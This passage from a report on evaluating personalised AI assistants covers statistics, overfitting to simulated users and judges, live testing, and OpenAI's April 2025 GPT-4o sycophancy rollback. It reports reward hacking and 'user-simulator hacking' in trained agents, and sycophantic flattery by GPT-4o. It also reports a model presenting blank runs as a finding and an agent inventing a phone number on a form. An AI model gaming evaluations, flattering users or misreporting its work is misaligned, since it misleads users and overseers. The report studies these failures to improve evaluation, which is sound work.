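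Changes in personalisation itself are even harder to detect. In the history-swap example, the personalisation effect fell from 4 points to 3 between versions. Comparing two such effects involves four scores instead of two, so the variance doubles if the effects are independent and each is as noisy as an ordinary gain. Confirming a 1-point change would then take about 47,000 scenarios at two per user. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real data. In samples from 48,445 records about jokes, the benefit of personalising became significant only at 25,000 records and above. A team with a few hundred scenarios should therefore use the swap to look for large changes.

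### Correcting for many comparisons

A team that tests ten groups or metrics at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten needs a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed) of 0.5% or less. Holm's method, which is never stricter, requires 0.5% or less only for the smallest p-value, then 5% divided by nine for the next smallest, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, which suits an exploratory search for problems.

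These corrections require more data. Bonferroni raises the number of scenarios needed by about 70% with ten tests, and Kotawala finds that it slightly more than doubles the number with 40 tests. Evaluators also need a stricter threshold if they check the results repeatedly during a run and stop once they look significant, and they need a fresh test if they pick the best of many candidates.

The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the team made, including those it doesn't report. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on 14,042 questions, which gives 36 pairs to compare. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which might have found some of those three gaps significant.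 For a release decision, the simplest protection is to choose one main measure before the test and use the others only to suggest what to investigate next.

### When the test is too small

Many teams can't run 940 scenarios, but a smaller test is still worth running if they report how uncertain the result is. For the 40-user design, they might write: "The new version passed 2 percentage points more scenarios than the old one (95% interval −6 to 10; 40 users, 400 scenarios, one trial each). The test had 80% power only for gains of about 12 points or more." The interval shows that the new version might be a good deal better or somewhat worse. Readers could take "no significant difference" to mean that the versions are equal, which the data don't show.

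To claim that nothing important has changed, a team has to choose a margin in advance, such as 3 points, and show that the whole interval lies within it. The interval from −6 to 10 fails that test. Kaplan also sets such bounds in advance and states how large a change could go undetected. Separate results for each kind of behaviour matter too, because in Kaplan's early tests some kinds changed while the overall score didn't.

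Teams should calculate a test's power for the smallest gain that would matter to them, chosen before anyone sees the results. Calculating power for the observed gain does not help because, as Kotawala points out, for a given comparison the resulting figure contains no more information than the p-value.

The usual confidence intervals often understate the uncertainty dramatically on small, specialised benchmarks, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, and correcting for clusters doesn't fully solve this. With ten templates, Qiu's ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time, and intervals that allowed for clustering contained it 85% of the time.

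A permutation test relies less on these approximations. The analyst tosses a coin for each user and, on heads, swaps the old and new versions' results on all of that user's scenarios. Once this is done for every user, the analyst recalculates the overall gain, then repeats the whole process thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled gains that are at least as large as the real one, in either direction. Keeping each user's scenarios together preserves the clustering, but it can't make up for having too few users.

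## Telling a real gain from a fit to the evaluation

A statistical test can show that a 6-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but not why the score rose. The new version may serve users better, or it may have become better at something that only the evaluation rewards. Suppose the simulated Ruth always approves the second hotel an assistant suggests. An assistant trained against her could learn to suggest a worse hotel first and the right one second. It would complete more bookings in the test, but real users would have to read about an extra hotel.

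An assistant can fit an evaluation in this way without anyone intending it. Training may reward the habit directly, or developers may keep changes that raise the score without knowing why.

### What an assistant can fit

| What it fits | How the score rises | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks | The prompt or the training data contains details of particular scenarios | The gain comes mostly from scenarios the developers worked on | New users and scenarios, with the usual simulator and judge |
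| The simulated user | The assistant learns what makes one simulator cooperate | The score keeps rising with the usual simulator but stalls or falls with another | The same scenarios with a simulator from another model family |
| The judge | The assistant adopts a style that the judge overrates | Answers get longer or warmer, while outcomes checked by code stay the same | Another judge, or people, regrade the same transcripts |
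| The rubric's wording | The assistant repeats phrases from the criteria | Answers call a hotel "quiet" without evidence | The same criteria in another writer's words, or a check of the facts |

These signs are only reasons to investigate, since longer answers may also be better. A fit to the judge is easy to confuse with a fit to the rubric because both change the grade of the same transcript. Evaluators can tell them apart by having the usual judge grade with reworded criteria, then having a new judge grade with the original criteria.

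### What happened when only the simulated user changed

The best evidence about assistants fitting a simulated user comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026). They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The copies differed only in the simulated user they trained with, and the same rubric and two LLM judges supplied the reward for all of them.

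All the simulated users ran on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest was a role-player, prompted to act as a user with a certain goal. A second version of the role-player took its opening message from a real conversation, and a third had random traits such as impatience. For the last simulator, the researchers fine-tuned the model on what real users had written in WildChat.

Training against the simplest role-player seemed to work very well. In conversations with that role-player, the judges' average score for the assistant rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100.

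The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant worked with two anonymous assistants for at least five turns. At each turn, the participant saw both assistants' answers side by side and chose the better one.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against the role-player, against the starting assistant | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
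| Trained against the fine-tuned simulator, against the starting assistant | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained against the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

People noticed no improvement in the assistant after training against the role-player, even though its reward rose by 20 points. Training against the fine-tuned simulator brought a modest but clear improvement.

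The two trained assistants also performed differently in tests with other simulated users. The second fine-tuned simulator in this table was trained on different WildChat conversations, and neither assistant was trained with it.

| Simulated user in the test | Starting assistant | Trained against the role-player | Trained against the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
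| Role-player with random traits | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants tied when tested with the simplest role-player but were almost 10 points apart with the second fine-tuned simulator. A developer could therefore have used that simulator to learn which assistant people would prefer, without recruiting participants.

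But changing the simulator while keeping the same judges is only a partial test. It would have missed that training against the role-player produced no gain people could detect, because the assistant trained this way still scored about 12 points more than the starting one, even with the second fine-tuned simulator. The judges that gave these scores had also supplied the training reward, so part of the remaining gain is probably a fit to the judges. The participants' comments are consistent with this. They liked the assistant's complete drafts and clean structure, but often found its writing stiff and too heavy on bullet points.

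Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, using three judges that had not been used in training. The assistant trained against the role-player beat the starting assistant in 55.4% of comparisons, and the one trained against the fine-tuned simulator did so in 68.4%. The second figure may overstate the benefit of the fine-tuned simulator, because its training data and WildBench both come from WildChat. The gap between the two trained assistants was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and was not significant in maths or coding. The researchers suggest that success in maths and coding depends mostly on solving the problem, while success in open-ended tasks depends on adapting to the user. If so, evaluations of personalisation are especially prone to this kind of overfitting.

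Making the role-player more realistic helped somewhat. Starting from a real opening message raised the trained assistant's win rate on WildBench from 55.4% to 59.9%, and with random traits it was 61.3%. Using a larger model for the role-player made no significant difference, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%.

The experiment covers only one family of small assistants, and the part with human participants covers only writing. Nobody has shown that a much stronger assistant would gain as little from training with a role-player. Still, the experiment gives developers good reason to distrust a rise in reward measured only with the simulator used in training.

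### Simulated users that are too predictable

A separate experiment rules out the judge as an explanation, because code calculated the reward from the final state of a database. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train customer service agents. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, either at a temperature of 0.1, which made its replies nearly predictable, or at 1.0, which made them more varied.

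During training, the reward rose faster and higher with the predictable simulated customer than with the more varied one. The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-bench with GPT-4.1 as the customer. On the shop tasks, the score of the agent trained with the predictable customer peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The same agent's score stayed high when the customer was DeepSeek-V3.2, the training simulator, so a team that tested only with that simulator would have missed the drop. With GPT-4.1, the score of the agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or improved, and eventually passed that of the first agent.

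Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking", and their main result needs the same check. Their best model scored 79.5% on τ²-bench, up from 40.7% for the model they started from. DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer in both tests, as it had in training. They used the more varied setting for this model, which should have limited the problem, but we don't know how large the gain would be with a different model simulating the customer.

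### A lower score is different from a smaller gain

An assistant may score lower with a new simulated user simply because that user is harder to serve. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, made users harder to serve without changing what they wanted. They replaced sentences in the simulated user's replies with "[inaudible]" at a fixed rate, which was 40% in the hardest setting. The table shows how a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did on shop tasks from τ²-bench.

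| Assistant | Success with complete replies | Success with 40% masking |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| Trained with complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| Trained with 40% masking | 47.1% | 39.2% |

When a trained assistant scores lower on a new test, evaluators have to run the untrained version on that test too, to tell whether the test is harder or the gain from training was lost. One assistant, trained with users who gave complete replies, lost 12.7 points when the replies became incomplete, but the untrained version lost 14.7. Training had raised success by 7.2 points with complete replies and by 9.2 with incomplete ones, so the gain carried over and the drop was not evidence of overfitting to talkative users. On a second benchmark, of restaurant, hotel and travel bookings, the gain shrank from 8.2 points with complete replies to 5.6 with incomplete ones.

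Standard training with less forthcoming users did not help. No assistant trained on incomplete replies served such users better than the one trained on complete replies by more than the variation between runs. A prompt that made an assistant ask for missing information five times as often barely changed its success on the booking tasks. The researchers' own training method did better on those tasks, but all the users were simulated. Real users who forget to mention something also leave no "[inaudible]" marker to show that it is missing.

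An exploratory part of the study shows why one check during training may not be enough. The researchers trained two assistants, each with a different size of model simulating the user. After four passes through the training tasks, each assistant did better with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed.

Testing with several unfamiliar users gives some protection against the quirks of any one of them. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used a panel of nine to test whether their simulator, built from human conversations, trained agents better than GPT-5.5 did. Across eight kinds of task, the agent trained with their simulator averaged 29.54 over the panel, and the one trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.10. The first agent scored higher with all nine users, by 1.46 to 4.55 points.

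The habits of one test simulator are unlikely to explain such a consistent lead. But it is weaker evidence than nine separate experiments would be, because the same two agents attempted the same kinds of task each time. All nine users were also language models, so they may share unrealistic habits. The comparison leaves out the agent's score before training, so it shows which simulator trained the better agent, but not how much of either agent's gain carried over.

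### Instructions that memorise the tasks

Developers can overfit to an evaluation without training the model, by adding advice to its prompt every time it fails a test. Some teams now leave this to an optimiser, a program that reads the agent's results and rewrites its prompt or other parts of its harness. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, compared three optimisers on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of jobs done by typing commands, such as setting up a web server. All three researchers work for RELAI.ai, which makes the optimiser that performed best.

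Each optimiser had 200 attempts to improve the same agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then added 10 new tasks and tested the agents on all 22. One optimiser, GEPA, raised the agent's success rate on the original 12 tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%. On all 22 tasks, the optimised agent scored 54.5%, lower than the original agent's 56.8%.

GEPA's prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103. Much of the new text was lessons for three named tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. One lesson was that, before setting up the web server, the agent should read the script that would check its work.

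With two trials per task, the gain on the original tasks was two successes in 24 trials, and the loss on the larger set was one in 44. Part of the change is hard to see in the larger set's result because that set includes the 12 tasks GEPA optimised on. If the trials on those tasks counted in both results, as the published percentages imply, subtracting them from the larger set's totals gives the results for the new tasks alone.

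| Agent | Successes on the 12 original tasks (24 trials) | Successes on the ten new tasks (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 10 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 |

On the new tasks, GEPA's agent fell from ten successes to seven. That drop could still be chance, but the optimiser had added details of particular tasks to the prompt.

RELAI-VCL, the company's own optimiser, rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. Wang and colleagues suggest that this rule also favours changes that work on new tasks. Their first-round results do not show that the rule is necessary, because Meta Harness has no such rule and had one more success on the new tasks than RELAI-VCL. Its main change was a general fix to how the agent detects that a command has finished. In a second round of optimisation, on all 22 tasks, RELAI-VCL's agent improved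 to 77.3% while Meta Harness's fell from 68.2% to 59.1%. This result fits the company's account better, but there are too few tasks to rank the methods with confidence.

New tasks from the same benchmark can also miss overfitting to features that its tasks share. RELAI-VCL's changes named no particular task, but they included an instruction for the agent to look for tests and checking scripts before finishing. That habit could help throughout Terminal-Bench but be useless in a job where no such script exists. A personal assistant could similarly learn a pattern shared by a whole suite, such as every scenario having exactly one relevant old chat.

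### When reusing a test does little harm

These failures do not mean that most rising scores are illusions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model *m* a single capability number, C, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

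where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this simple formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. If high scores came mostly from fitting individual benchmarks, one number per model could not describe them so well. The researchers also found some specialisation. Several Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images.

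The analysis is less reassuring about a single release, because the models range from very weak to very strong. If overfitting raised one model's score by a few points, the overall pattern would hardly change. The analysis also excludes systems that developers had heavily optimised for one benchmark, and its data mostly cover general abilities such as maths and coding, with little on how well a model serves a particular person.

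Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tried to explain why reusing a test set often does so little harm. They cite earlier work in which researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a heavily used image benchmark, by following the original procedure. Models scored lower on the new set, but most of the improvements between models carried over. A study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions also found little serious overfitting.

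The proposed explanation is that successful methods are usually short to describe, and a short description has no room for the details of thousands of test cases. The researchers tested this with AI agents on eight machine learning tasks:

1. An agent tried up to several hundred ways of training a model, guided by scores on a validation set.
2. Another model summarised the successful method in at most 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.
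3. A fresh agent received the summary and the training data, but not the validation set, and tried to reproduce the result.

The fresh agents came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. Such a short summary could have carried little information about the validation set, so the methods themselves were evidently good.

The researchers then provoked overfitting by giving agents the validation data and telling them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the result was more than 10% better on the validation data than on fresh data. When a new agent tried to reproduce the results from a summary of at most 128 tokens, it failed in all 38 of these, but in only 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce a result from a short summary was therefore a good indicator of severe overfitting.

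A team can use this test when a new version of the assistant gets Ruth's train fare right more often. A developer who has never seen the development scenarios rebuilds the change from one sentence, such as "Compare the expiry date of any discount card with the date of travel." If the rebuilt version keeps the gain, the improvement doesn't depend on memorised details about Ruth.

However, a fit to the judge would also pass this test, because "Write longer answers and sound warmer" is a short instruction too. The argument is only about overfitting to a sample of cases, so it can't be used to show that the grader rewards what users want.

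It also offers much less protection to a small suite. In one of the researchers' calculations, an agent has 50 tries on 5,000 validation cases and learns only whether each try beat the previous best. With 95% confidence, its measured accuracy after the seventh improvement is within 4.7 points of the truth. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so with 400 independent scenarios the same guarantee would be

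4.7 × √(5,000 / 400) = 16.6 points.

The actual error may be much smaller, but a team with 400 scenarios cannot rely on the guarantee to confirm a gain of 6 points.

Even intensive optimisation can produce gains that carry over. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the company Weco AI that proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent's code over eight days. The agent could see its ordinary task scores, but the system used a separate set of hidden scores to decide which rewrites to keep. It kept seven, and the hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

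That rise may be partly luck, because the system kept the highest of many noisy hidden scores. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the starting agent and two improved versions on four benchmarks that the system had not used for selection. Both improved versions beat the starting agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything used for selection. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking, meaning a higher score without better work, fell from 55% to 32%.

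The later improved version did worse than the earlier one on two of the outside benchmarks, although its hidden score was higher. Some of the later progress may have been specific to the selection tasks, or the difference may be noise. The company was also testing its own system on work with clear numerical goals, which few personal tasks have. But the study is good evidence that repeated optimisation can bring real improvement when the scores used for selection stay hidden and the final test uses outside benchmarks.

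### A procedure for diagnosing a gain

The team starts with the checks that need the fewest resources. At every step, it compares the old and new versions under the same conditions and reports the gain with its 95% interval.

1. **Repeat the comparison on the development set.** If most of the gain disappears in fresh trials, much of it was luck.
2. **Read what changed.** Search the prompt, the stored examples and any training data for names, dates and phrases from the scenarios or the rubric. Remove them and run the comparison again.
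3. **Regrade the transcripts.** Look first at outcomes that code can check, such as bookings. Then try reworded criteria with the usual judge, and a new judge with the original criteria.
4. **Test new users.** Keep the simulator and judge the same. If the users come from the same generator as the development set, add some from another source.
5. **Change the simulated user.** Run the same new scenarios with at least two simulators from other model families. One of them should give less information.
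6. **Ask people to grade the conversations.** They should see the user's goals but not which version produced each result.

The team should choose its candidate before step 4, because the later steps use held-out material. If the gain disappears when the team changes both the judge and the simulator, running the old judge with the new simulator helps show which change was responsible.

### A worked verdict

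Suppose, with invented figures, that a new version of the assistant scores 6 points higher than the old one on the development set. The gain appears again in a repeat run, and the team finds no scenario details in the prompt. Regrading the development transcripts changes little. The team then tests the assistant on 470 new users with two scenarios each, the size worked out earlier for detecting a 5-point gain and the same size as the development set. To save money, the team has human raters grade only one scenario per user.

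| Test | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Development users, usual simulator and judge | 6 points | 2.5 to 9.5 |
| New users, usual simulator and judge | 4 points | 0.5 to 7.5 |
| New users, new simulator, usual judge | 1 point | −2.5 to 4.5 |
| New users, new simulator, human raters | 0 points | −4.5 to 4.5 |

The data are too noisy to attribute exactly 2 points of the gain to familiar users, 3 to the simulator and 1 to the judge. If the errors in two rows are independent, the difference between their gains has a margin of error of at least 5 points, so each of these drops could be chance, including the last one, from 1 point to 0.

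The drop from 4 points to 1 is still worth investigating. Both rows use the same scenarios, so the team can get a more precise estimate by comparing the results user by user. It can also read the transcripts. Suppose the new version ends its first message with "Is there anything else I should know?" The usual simulator responds by listing every hidden goal, including that Ruth's father can't climb stairs. The new simulator answers, "No, that's everything." The new version's advantage would then depend largely on a simulated user that reveals its hidden goals when asked a general question.

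To test whether the judge also contributed, human raters could grade the new users' conversations with the usual simulator, where the judge found a 4-point gain. If the raters also found a gain of about 4 points, the judge would be sound and the simulator would be the likely cause. If they found no gain, the judge would be overrating the new version too.

On the evidence so far, the team should not announce that the assistant serves users better. It could fairly report: "The new version scored 4 points higher with new users played by our usual simulator. We found no clear gain with a different simulator or with human raters, although our tests could have missed a gain of up to about 4 points." The team may still release the new version if it is cheaper or faster and a loss of similar size would be acceptable. Before using the simulator again, the team should stop it from listing hidden goals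 when asked a general question, then retest both versions.

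## Checking the result with real users and real work

The human raters in that example knew the users' goals only from a scenario file, and none of them took the trip. A real user knows things that no file contains, such as whether the weekend went well and whether she would trust the assistant with another one. Developers can collect this evidence in several ways.

| Method | What it observes | Usual time | What it can miss |
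|---|---|---|---|
| User study | Recruited people try both versions, often on set tasks, and compare them | Weeks, with recruitment | Anything that happens after the session |
| Limited release | Staff or volunteers use the new version in their own lives and report problems | Weeks | How the old version would have done, and people unlike the volunteers |
| A/B test | The behaviour of users whom the developer randomly assigns to the old or new version | Days to weeks | Goals that behaviour doesn't reveal, and late failures |
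| Explicit feedback | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, ratings and complaints | Minutes after a reply | People who don't vote, and faults they haven't noticed |
| Expert grading of real work | Whether finished work meets a professional standard | Days for each round | Whether the person who asked for the work could use it |

The 283-person writing study described earlier could show which assistant people preferred while they wrote, but not whether anyone's personal statement won them a place. A limited release can last long enough to measure outcomes like that, but it has no comparison group. If 70% of volunteers say their trips went well, that doesn't show whether the new version is better, because the figure with the old version might have been 60% or 80%.

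An A/B test allows a fair comparison between two versions because random assignment makes the groups alike on average. For an assistant with memory, the developer should assign each person to one version rather than assign each conversation separately. Otherwise Ruth might plan her trip with one version and change it with the other, which would then be working from notes the first version wrote. Both groups should start with their existing histories, and the test has to last long enough for a new memory system to collect useful information.

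Uncommon failures need large groups. Because different people use each version, the noise from both groups adds up, and the number of users needed for each version is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. To detect a fall in cancelled bookings from 6% to 5%, a team needs about 8,200 users for each version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

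In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The fullest account is OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

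The company had four kinds of checks before release:

- Offline evaluations, which covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good.
- Safety evaluations dealt mainly with harm by malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. No test that could inform the launch tracked sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
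- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Some worried about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the new version. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

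A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI's A/B tests look at votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and users' votes were also a reward in training. A model that has learned to win votes will tend to do well in such a test whether or not it helps people, and adding participants would only make the same measurement more precise.

OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention to its testers, though that is easier to say in hindsight. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it didn't say in the post-mortem how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. A team can't hold back every release that somebody finds odd, but it can test whether the doubt is justified. OpenAI could have collected a few dozen conversations in which the user was mistaken or upset, run the old and new versions on them, and had people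 grade the replies without knowing which version wrote them.

The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, try some versions with volunteers first, and publish known limitations with each update.

The 2026 experiments described earlier strengthened the concern about memory by showing that it can make models much more sycophantic. ChatGPT now draws on far more of its users' past conversations than it used to, but none of the three tests OpenAI reported with its 2026 memory system would show that the assistant had begun to flatter people.

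### Why approval, use and success can differ

People usually rate an answer before they know how things turned out. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth on 15 February that her trip is booked, and she presses thumbs-up. On 13 March, a ticket inspector tells her that her discount card expired three weeks ago. A two-week A/B test would already have ended and counted her thumbs-up as a success. In its first statement on the GPT-4o episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

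Approval can also fall when the assistant gets better. Ruth may be annoyed to hear that her card will expire before she travels, and someone with a poor business plan may prefer a version of the assistant that praises it.

The amount of use is even harder to interpret. An assistant that improves enough to book a trip in two messages instead of nine will receive fewer messages. Use can rise because people trust the assistant with more of their affairs or because they have to keep correcting its mistakes, so a team also needs to know whether the tasks were completed correctly.

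### Measures closer to the user's goal

| Measure | Example from Ruth's trip | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Later corrections | She writes "No, two rooms" after the assistant has said it is finished | People who give up correct nothing |
| Undone actions | She cancels the hotel the next day | Plans change for other reasons |
| Repeated requests | She asks for the same train again in a new chat | Some jobs recur every week |
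| A question days later | "Did you get the trip you wanted?" on 15 March | Many people don't reply |
| Judgement on reflection | She reviews what the assistant booked and what else was available, then says whether she would want the same again | It takes time, and luck affects the answer |

An A/B test removes some of these problems. About as many people in each group will cancel hotels because of illness, so those cancellations don't bias the comparison. Users who give up can still bias it, because a worse version may cause more people to abandon tasks and so receive fewer corrections. The team should count abandoned tasks as well as corrected ones.

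Survey results can miss a great deal when some people don't reply. Suppose 1,000 people use each version, and the team later asks them all whether they got what they wanted.

| Version | Replies | "Yes" | Share of replies | Possible share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 300 | 210 | 70% | 21% to 91% |
| New | 200 | 160 | 80% | 16% to 96% |

The last column shows the range of possible results, from every non-responder saying no to every non-responder saying yes. The new version looks 10 points better, but that could be because its disappointed users stopped answering. To check, the team can pick 100 non-responders at random from each group and try hard to reach them, for example by paying them for a short phone call. Their answers would show whether non-responders differ from the users who replied.

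The question should come after the event it concerns. For Ruth, that means after the weekend rather than a fixed number of days after the booking. Sending it as a plain survey is also better than having the assistant ask, because people may give kinder answers to a friendly assistant than on a form.

Of these measures, judgement on reflection comes closest to what an evaluation of personalisation is meant to measure. The annotators who rated personalised answers in an earlier section had to guess what would suit a stranger, whereas Ruth knows what suits her. Reflection also gives people who enjoyed being agreed with a chance to say they would rather have heard an objection. But a sensible booking can still end in a cancelled train, so the team should ask separately whether things went well and whether the assistant chose well given what it could have known.

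### Expert grading of real work

Users can't always see what is wrong with the work they receive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore tested models on its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model had about as much context as a new employee would get and made one attempt without human help.

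In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each producing work that met 65% of the items on the grading rubric. The paper still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models it was testing.

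The November round compared six newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In October, the two leaders had tied on Epoch's tasks and had close index scores of 166 and 169. So two models with similar index scores can do equally well on real work, or one can do clearly better. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason to leave this grading to people.

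The 17-point gap would have a 95% interval of about 0 to 34 points if the November round was about as large as October's and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The models' order may also change with the type of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, but found it poor at software engineering. A company that wants to know which model suits its own work has to grade the models on a sample of it.

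Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful but makes progress over time harder to track. A model that scores 100% on one task and 60% on ten others averages 64%, and its average falls to 60% when the solved task is removed. Older models' averages need to be recalculated whenever the set of tasks changes.

A stricter measure is whether a client would accept the result. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare an AI agent's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best score has risen from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had a better harness, so not all of the rise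 is due to the models.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect models that improve on this and two similar benchmarks to be more useful in practice, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could take over whole jobs. The freelance projects also differ from a personal assistant's work because they come with a brief, while Ruth's request leaves out most of what she wants.

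### Open-world evaluations

Some tasks are too long and messy to include in a fixed test set. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for studying a few of them closely. An open-world evaluation gives an agent a long task, usually in a real setting. People may help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, and researchers then read the logs instead of relying on a score.

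In the first experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It wrote the app, prepared the privacy policy and forms, and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People stepped in five times, but only once because the agent had made a mistake, which was losing track of where its login details were.

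The logs also recorded the agent inventing a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, which a check of the App Store would have missed. The researchers had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to make up the number. The same could happen in any evaluation that penalises an assistant for asking questions. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing, so approval was also a weak check of quality.

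The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. Setting up the accounts and software took eight hours of people's time and another $50. A much larger project, in which Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler (a program that turns code into a form a computer can run), cost about $20,000.

At these prices researchers can afford few runs, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that results can vary more between runs of one agent than between two agents. The internet also changes, so the same test can't be repeated next year. These evaluations can therefore show that an agent can do something, but they can't rank two versions of an assistant. Ruth's developers could let a few consenting colleagues plan real trips, with a spending limit and a person watching, which would be most useful for finding failures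 that nobody had thought to write into a scenario.

### Comparing predicted and observed gains

Live tests are too slow and expensive to run after every change, so most decisions will still depend on offline evaluation. A team can check how far to trust it by keeping a record. Before each live test, the team writes down the gain that each offline test predicts, and afterwards it adds the gain among real users. In this invented record, the scenario suite measures the share of held-out scenarios the assistant passes, and a separate test measures the share of answers that an LLM judge rates as suiting the user. The live gain is the rise in the share of users who said afterwards that they got what they wanted.

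| Release | Gain on the scenario suite | Gain in the judge's rating | Live gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 points | 5 points | 4 points |
| 2 | 2 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| 3 | 8 points | 6 points | 5 points |
| 4 | 3 points | 7 points | 1 point |
| 5 | 5 points | 9 points | 2 points |
| 6 | 1 point | 8 points | −1 point |

The scenario suite always overestimates the live gain, by 1 to 3 points, but it ranks the releases in nearly the right order. Its correlation with the live gain is 0.97. A straight line fitted to the six results predicts a live gain of about 4 points for a 7-point gain on the suite.

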